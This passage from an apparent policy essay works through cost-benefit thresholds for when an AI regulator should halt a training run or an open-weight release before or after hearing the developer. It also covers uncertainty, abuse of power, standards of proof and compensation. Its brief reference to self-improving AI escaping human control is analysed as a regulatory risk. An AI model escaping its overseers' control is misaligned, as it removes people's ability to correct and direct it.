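*K* doesn't grow with the length of the hearing, so *T* no longer cancels out. If *K* is $1 billion and *p* is 10%, the body should hear the company first if it can finish the hearing in under about 16 days. Holding a seven-day hearing first would cost $700 million in expected danger, while stopping first would cost about $1.2 billion.

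| Chance that the activity is dangerous | Hear first if the hearing takes less than |
|---|---|
| 4% | Any length of time |
| 5% | 380 days |
| 10% | 16 days |
| 20% | 5 days |
| 50% | 1 day |

*K* can represent a loss of safety as well as money. With these figures, *K* is $1 billion if the company's silence raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. But there is little evidence that fair procedure changes how companies cooperate, so *K* could be much smaller. If *K* is zero, the 4.8% threshold applies again.

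The body can also change *T*. At a 10% suspicion, it should stop first if a hearing takes 60 days, but it could hear the company first if it had a panel ready to decide in ten. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI now while building the capacity to regulate it well later. Standing reviewers would fit that strategy, since they cost little until needed and give officials a choice they wouldn't otherwise have.

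A prior hearing also warns the company, and this calculation leaves out the cost of that warning. Suppose the warning creates a 5% chance that a company with a dangerous model hides a copy and runs it for a year. At the same daily risk, the copy has about a 3.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. If *p* is 10%, the warning adds about $1.8 billion to the expected cost of a prior hearing, more than enough to reverse the answer for a seven-day hearing. Securing the weights first would avoid most of that cost without stopping the activity.

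For a state, *K* could be far larger, since a government that feels wronged might leave the regime. If *K* is $100 billion, the body should hear the state first even at 50% suspicion, unless the hearing would take more than about 105 days. A stop would also prevent nothing if the state ignored it. The body should therefore usually offer a government a very fast prior hearing, and have other countries ready to withhold chips if the government uses the time to build.

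### Acts that nobody can reverse

Publishing a model's weights needs a separate calculation. A dangerous training run adds a little risk each day, so stopping it a week later still prevents most of that risk. Publishing the weights incurs all the future risk at once, because nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose people use the published weights for ten years, with the same one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe each day if the model is dangerous. The chance of a catastrophe over the ten years is then about 31%, and the expected loss from publishing a dangerous model is about $3.1 trillion. Holding a harmless release for a 30-day hearing costs $1.5 billion in delay and $1 billion in lost cooperation. The hold is worthwhile if the model has more than about a 0.08% chance, or one in 1,200, of being dangerous.

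The length of the hearing matters here because only the loss caused by the hold grows with it. If the hearing takes a year, the threshold rises to about 0.6%. A developer of open-weight models therefore has a strong claim to a quick decision, even if its claim to publish while it waits is weak. The law could avoid many of these disputes by requiring developers to announce a release early enough for a hearing to finish first.

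The review process should also specify what happens if reviewers miss their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that requires a federal evaluation before a model's release but doesn't let the evaluator block it. If the evaluator misses its deadline, the developer can go ahead. The institute points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. Letting the release proceed by default may be tolerable for a hosted model, but not for open weights.

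### Once an interim order holds

If an interim order succeeds in stopping the activity, each extra day of hearing adds nothing to the public's risk, but it costs a harmless company another $50 million. Officials then can't use public safety as a reason to refuse witnesses, disclosure of the evidence or time to prepare a defence, although they may still need to protect dangerous information.

The accused should usually be able to choose the pace. A company with its test records ready may want a decision in three days, while one that needs to hire a biologist may accept a three-week wait for a better chance of winning. The body can limit how long a case takes, to save its staff's time and to protect users who lose out while the model is offline.

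This argument fails if the order doesn't fully stop the activity. A company might be running a hidden copy, or a government might be continuing the work at another site. Each day of argument then leaves the public at risk, so the body should first make sure that the activity has stopped.

Real hearings also reach wrong decisions, so extending one can be worthwhile even when the company wants it to end. Suppose another week of testing lowers the chance of clearing a dangerous activity from 5% to 4%, and that an activity cleared by mistake would run for a year. If *p* is 10%, the extra week prevents about $360 million of expected harm. The expected loss from delaying a harmless company is about $315 million, so the week is barely worthwhile. A second extra week would not be worthwhile if it improved accuracy by half as much.

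### Guesses about catastrophe

The values of *p*, *h* and *L* are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Without *K*, the threshold for stopping first is 4.8% if the daily chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, but about 0.5% if it is one in 1,000 and 33% if it is one in 100,000.

Informed people also disagree about whether there is much danger. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that slowing AI development would probably be good if someone could do it effectively, because AI that improves itself might escape human control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that people had issued similar warnings three years earlier and humans were still around. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an activity with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each day would still have about a 90% chance of going three years without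 one.

In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) warns that leaving catastrophes out of the calculation because nobody can quantify them could seriously distort the result.

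Reviewers can sometimes decide using a range of probabilities. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which involves checking whether the decision would be the same anywhere within the plausible range. If reviewers agree that *p* is between 10% and 40%, and the threshold is 4.8%, they can approve a stop without agreeing on a figure. If they can only say that *p* is between 1% and 20%, they need more evidence or another rule.

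One such rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense under three conditions: people can't assign probabilities, they care little about what they give up by being cautious, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Economists have objected that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people can assign probabilities, which they can't do under Knightian uncertainty.

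Sunstein is more worried about what society gives up by being cautious. A society that spent whatever it took to eliminate each of a thousand possible catastrophes could have nothing left to prevent serious harms that are 90% likely. Eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health and wealth. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the possible catastrophe is real, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

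His argument supports a two-week pause much better than an indefinite ban. In the illustration, the pause costs a harmless company $700 million, but it gives officials time to find out whether the danger is real. A ban could sacrifice the gains that Sunstein thinks regulators should consider, so it needs better evidence.

A related objection is that a large enough *L* justifies any stop. If a catastrophe killed everyone alive, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, *L* would be $80 quadrillion. The threshold would fall to about one in 160,000, and counting future generations would lower it further.

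However, a stop can also add to the danger, for instance by helping a less careful developer take the lead. At a suspicion of one in 160,000, continuing carries a less than one in a billion chance of catastrophe each day. A stop that raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by one in a billion a day would do more harm than good, and nobody can estimate such small effects. The law should therefore require specific evidence of a credible danger before officials can rely on the size of *L*.

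Stopping a model may also remove only part of the danger. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. If stopping one model removes a tenth of the danger, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. Officials should have to explain how much of the danger the order would remove, as well as how bad a catastrophe would be.

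### How much abuse to tolerate

Even good estimates don't help if officials use the power for another purpose. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to punish Anthropic. A body that can stop a company overnight on a 5% suspicion is attractive to anyone who wants to punish a critic or help the company's rivals.

In *Optimal Abuse of Power* (2015), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that a government shouldn't try to reduce abuse to zero. Preventing every abuse would cost too much, and the inspectors and judges who did it could abuse their own powers. Strict limits on officials also leave private companies freer to abuse their power. And as the economy and technology change faster, a government that always waits until it is sure will act too late. He concludes that some abuse is an unavoidable by-product of a government that does enough good.

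The political theorist Jon Elster doubts that anyone can find the best compromise between values such as expertise and impartiality, because that would require knowing both what a good outcome is and how institutions produce it. Vermeule replies that lawmakers don't need to know what the best compromise is. They can often tell whether a particular change would help, and can keep making helpful changes until they can no longer tell.

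For example, lawmakers could require an independent official to approve each stop. If *p* is 10%, a day's delay adds $100 million in expected danger but saves $45 million in expected costs to a harmless company, for a net cost of $55 million. A baseless two-week stop costs $1.7 billion, including *K*. A one-day review is therefore worthwhile if it blocks more than about one baseless order in every 31. A one-week review has to block nearly one in four.

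In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book on the same subject, Jonathan Turley (2015) objects that Vermeule never properly defines the risks he wants to balance or says how much each should count. The balancing can then reflect what the person doing it already wanted. Turley also argues that the growth of executive power can itself threaten a constitution's survival.

The risk that unchecked orders contribute to the loss of constitutional government is a serious problem for a body that justifies its powers by the size of a possible catastrophe. If that loss is also valued at $10 trillion, a one-in-100,000 chance that an order contributes to it adds $100 million to the order's expected cost. Nobody knows the real figure, but leaving it out is as arbitrary as leaving out the danger from AI.

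Vermeule is right that zero abuse is the wrong goal, but his argument about speed applies only to safeguards that delay a stop order. A hearing after the order, a permanent record of who requested it, and published reasons with dangerous details removed don't delay it, so a legislature that wants fast action has little reason to give them up.

### Many small stops

An order that looks cheap on its own can also become expensive when a body repeats it. Suppose the body makes 20 two-week stops a year, each on a 5% suspicion. On average, 19 are wrongful. The 20 stops cost about $32 billion, including lost cooperation, and prevent about $14 billion in expected harm. A body that ignored *K* would approve all 20, because 5% is just above the 4.8% threshold.

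*K* may also grow if the body uses its emergency power too freely, which would weaken the case for using it again. A company might forgive one mistake, but an industry that sees 19 will expect more. If *K* doubles to $2 billion, a body with a 10% suspicion should hear the company first whenever the hearing takes less than about 33 days, up from 16.

Officials could also ban a company for a year by issuing twenty-six two-week orders in a row, and they might never have to justify more than two weeks at a time. The law should count all the time a company has spent under orders based on the same evidence.

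### Standards of proof

A 10% chance of catastrophe can justify an order to stop, but setting the threshold that low shouldn't excuse careless evidence. The law could require officials to show that the underlying facts, such as which version of a model they tested and what it did, are probably true. They would then have to show that those facts indicate at least a specified chance of serious danger, perhaps 5% for an interim order.

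After a full hearing, the estimate should rest on better evidence, but the percentage shouldn't automatically rise to 50%. Officials could act immediately on one alarming test, but they should need a repeat test with the same result to keep the order in force for months.

Measures that only punish need a higher standard of proof, because delaying a fine doesn't prolong the danger. Officials should have to show at least that the company probably broke the rules. A measure that would permanently close a company may need stronger proof, unless a temporary order can't control the danger. American law already requires clear and convincing evidence for some severe measures, such as ending a parent's rights over a child.

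Lawmakers also have to decide who must prove what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two international statements on environmental risk. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. For AI, Wingspread's rule makes more sense for publishing the weights of a very capable model than for an ordinary training run. Nobody can prove that a model is perfectly safe, so even for publishing weights, the developer should have to pass specified tests rather than disprove every possible danger.

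### Expiry dates

An expiry date gives officials a reason to hurry. It should allow enough time to repeat the main test and hear the company's answer. Renewal should depend on what officials have learned since.

Suppose *p* is 10%, and a second laboratory repeats the test. The test gives an alarming result for 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. An alarming result raises *p* to about 33%, which justifies renewing the order. A reassuring result lowers it to about 1.4%, so the body should let the activity resume.

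That 1.4% is still well above the 0.08% threshold for holding an open-weight release for a month. The body could let the company finish training and use the model on its own computers, but make it wait for more tests before publishing the weights. If each restriction had its own expiry date, the company could recover much of what it had lost without exposing the public to an irreversible risk.

### Compensation

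Eldridge could have received his missed payments if he had won, but a company that loses two weeks to a wrongful stop usually has no similar remedy. In private lawsuits, someone who obtains an interim order normally has to post a bond, which can compensate the other side if the order proves wrong but also limits how much that side can recover. In the case Posner decided, the bond was $5 million.

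An AI enforcement body could promise similar compensation. Someone other than the company would still bear the cost of a mistake, but the promise may preserve cooperation. It would also let the body justify acting before a hearing more often. For example, if compensation reduces *K* from $1 billion to $200 million, then at a 10% suspicion the body should hear the company first only if it can finish in about three days.

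Paying compensation from the body's own budget might make officials too timid. At a 10% suspicion, a two-week stop would cost the body an average of $630 million, while the $1.4 billion of expected harm it prevented would not appear in any accounts. A separate fund, financed by a levy on frontier developers, would spread the cost across the industry. The body's own budget would then cover only compensation for late decisions.

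The fund should cover idle chips, wages and other costs that an auditor can check, but not the profits that a company hoped to make from an unfinished model. It shouldn't pay a company that caused the mistake by hiding information. A small AI developer might need its first payment before the hearing ends, with a duty to repay if it loses. In Posner's case, a supplier went bankrupt two months after the interim order, and he acknowledged that money from the bond might come too late to save it.
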